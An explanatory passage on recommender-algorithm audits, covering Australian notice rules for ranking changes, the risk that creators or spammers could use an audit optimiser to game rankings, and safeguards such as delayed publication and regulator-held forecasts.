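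Australian policymakers came closer to addressing creators' concerns with a plan, described by Chiou and Tucker, to make platforms give news businesses 28 days' notice of algorithm changes likely to affect their traffic. Facebook's 2018 announcement would have missed that deadline by ten days. Notice helps publishers prepare, but a platform can give it without predicting how they will respond.

### Could the audit help creators game the system?

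Hron and colleagues warn that someone could use their optimiser to game a real recommender, and consider this perhaps the most important risk of their work. They think it is especially relevant to proposals to make ranking code public.

But the program needs the user embeddings, the share rule and the positions of rival items, and a creator would still have to turn its output into a video. AI tools that learn from actual rankings may be more practical.

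Creators also experiment already. The Spanish parties learned that attacks worked even though they couldn't see Facebook's formula, and BuzzFeed could compare thousands of its own posts. Large publishers and parties would therefore gain less from the optimiser than newcomers, who have no such records. The greatest danger may come from spammers with many accounts, because the optimiser would let them avoid the failed posts that might otherwise expose them.

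The risk that creators will exploit an audit depends on what the auditor publishes. A warning that a proposed formula rewards arguments is of little use to creators once the platform has changed that formula. Releasing current user embeddings with a working optimiser would help them far more, and would also threaten users' privacy. Independent auditors could work on the platform's secure computers and publish their forecasts after launch, once the platform has had a chance to fix the problems. Lodging a dated copy with a regulator would prevent the auditors or the platform from changing the forecasts later.
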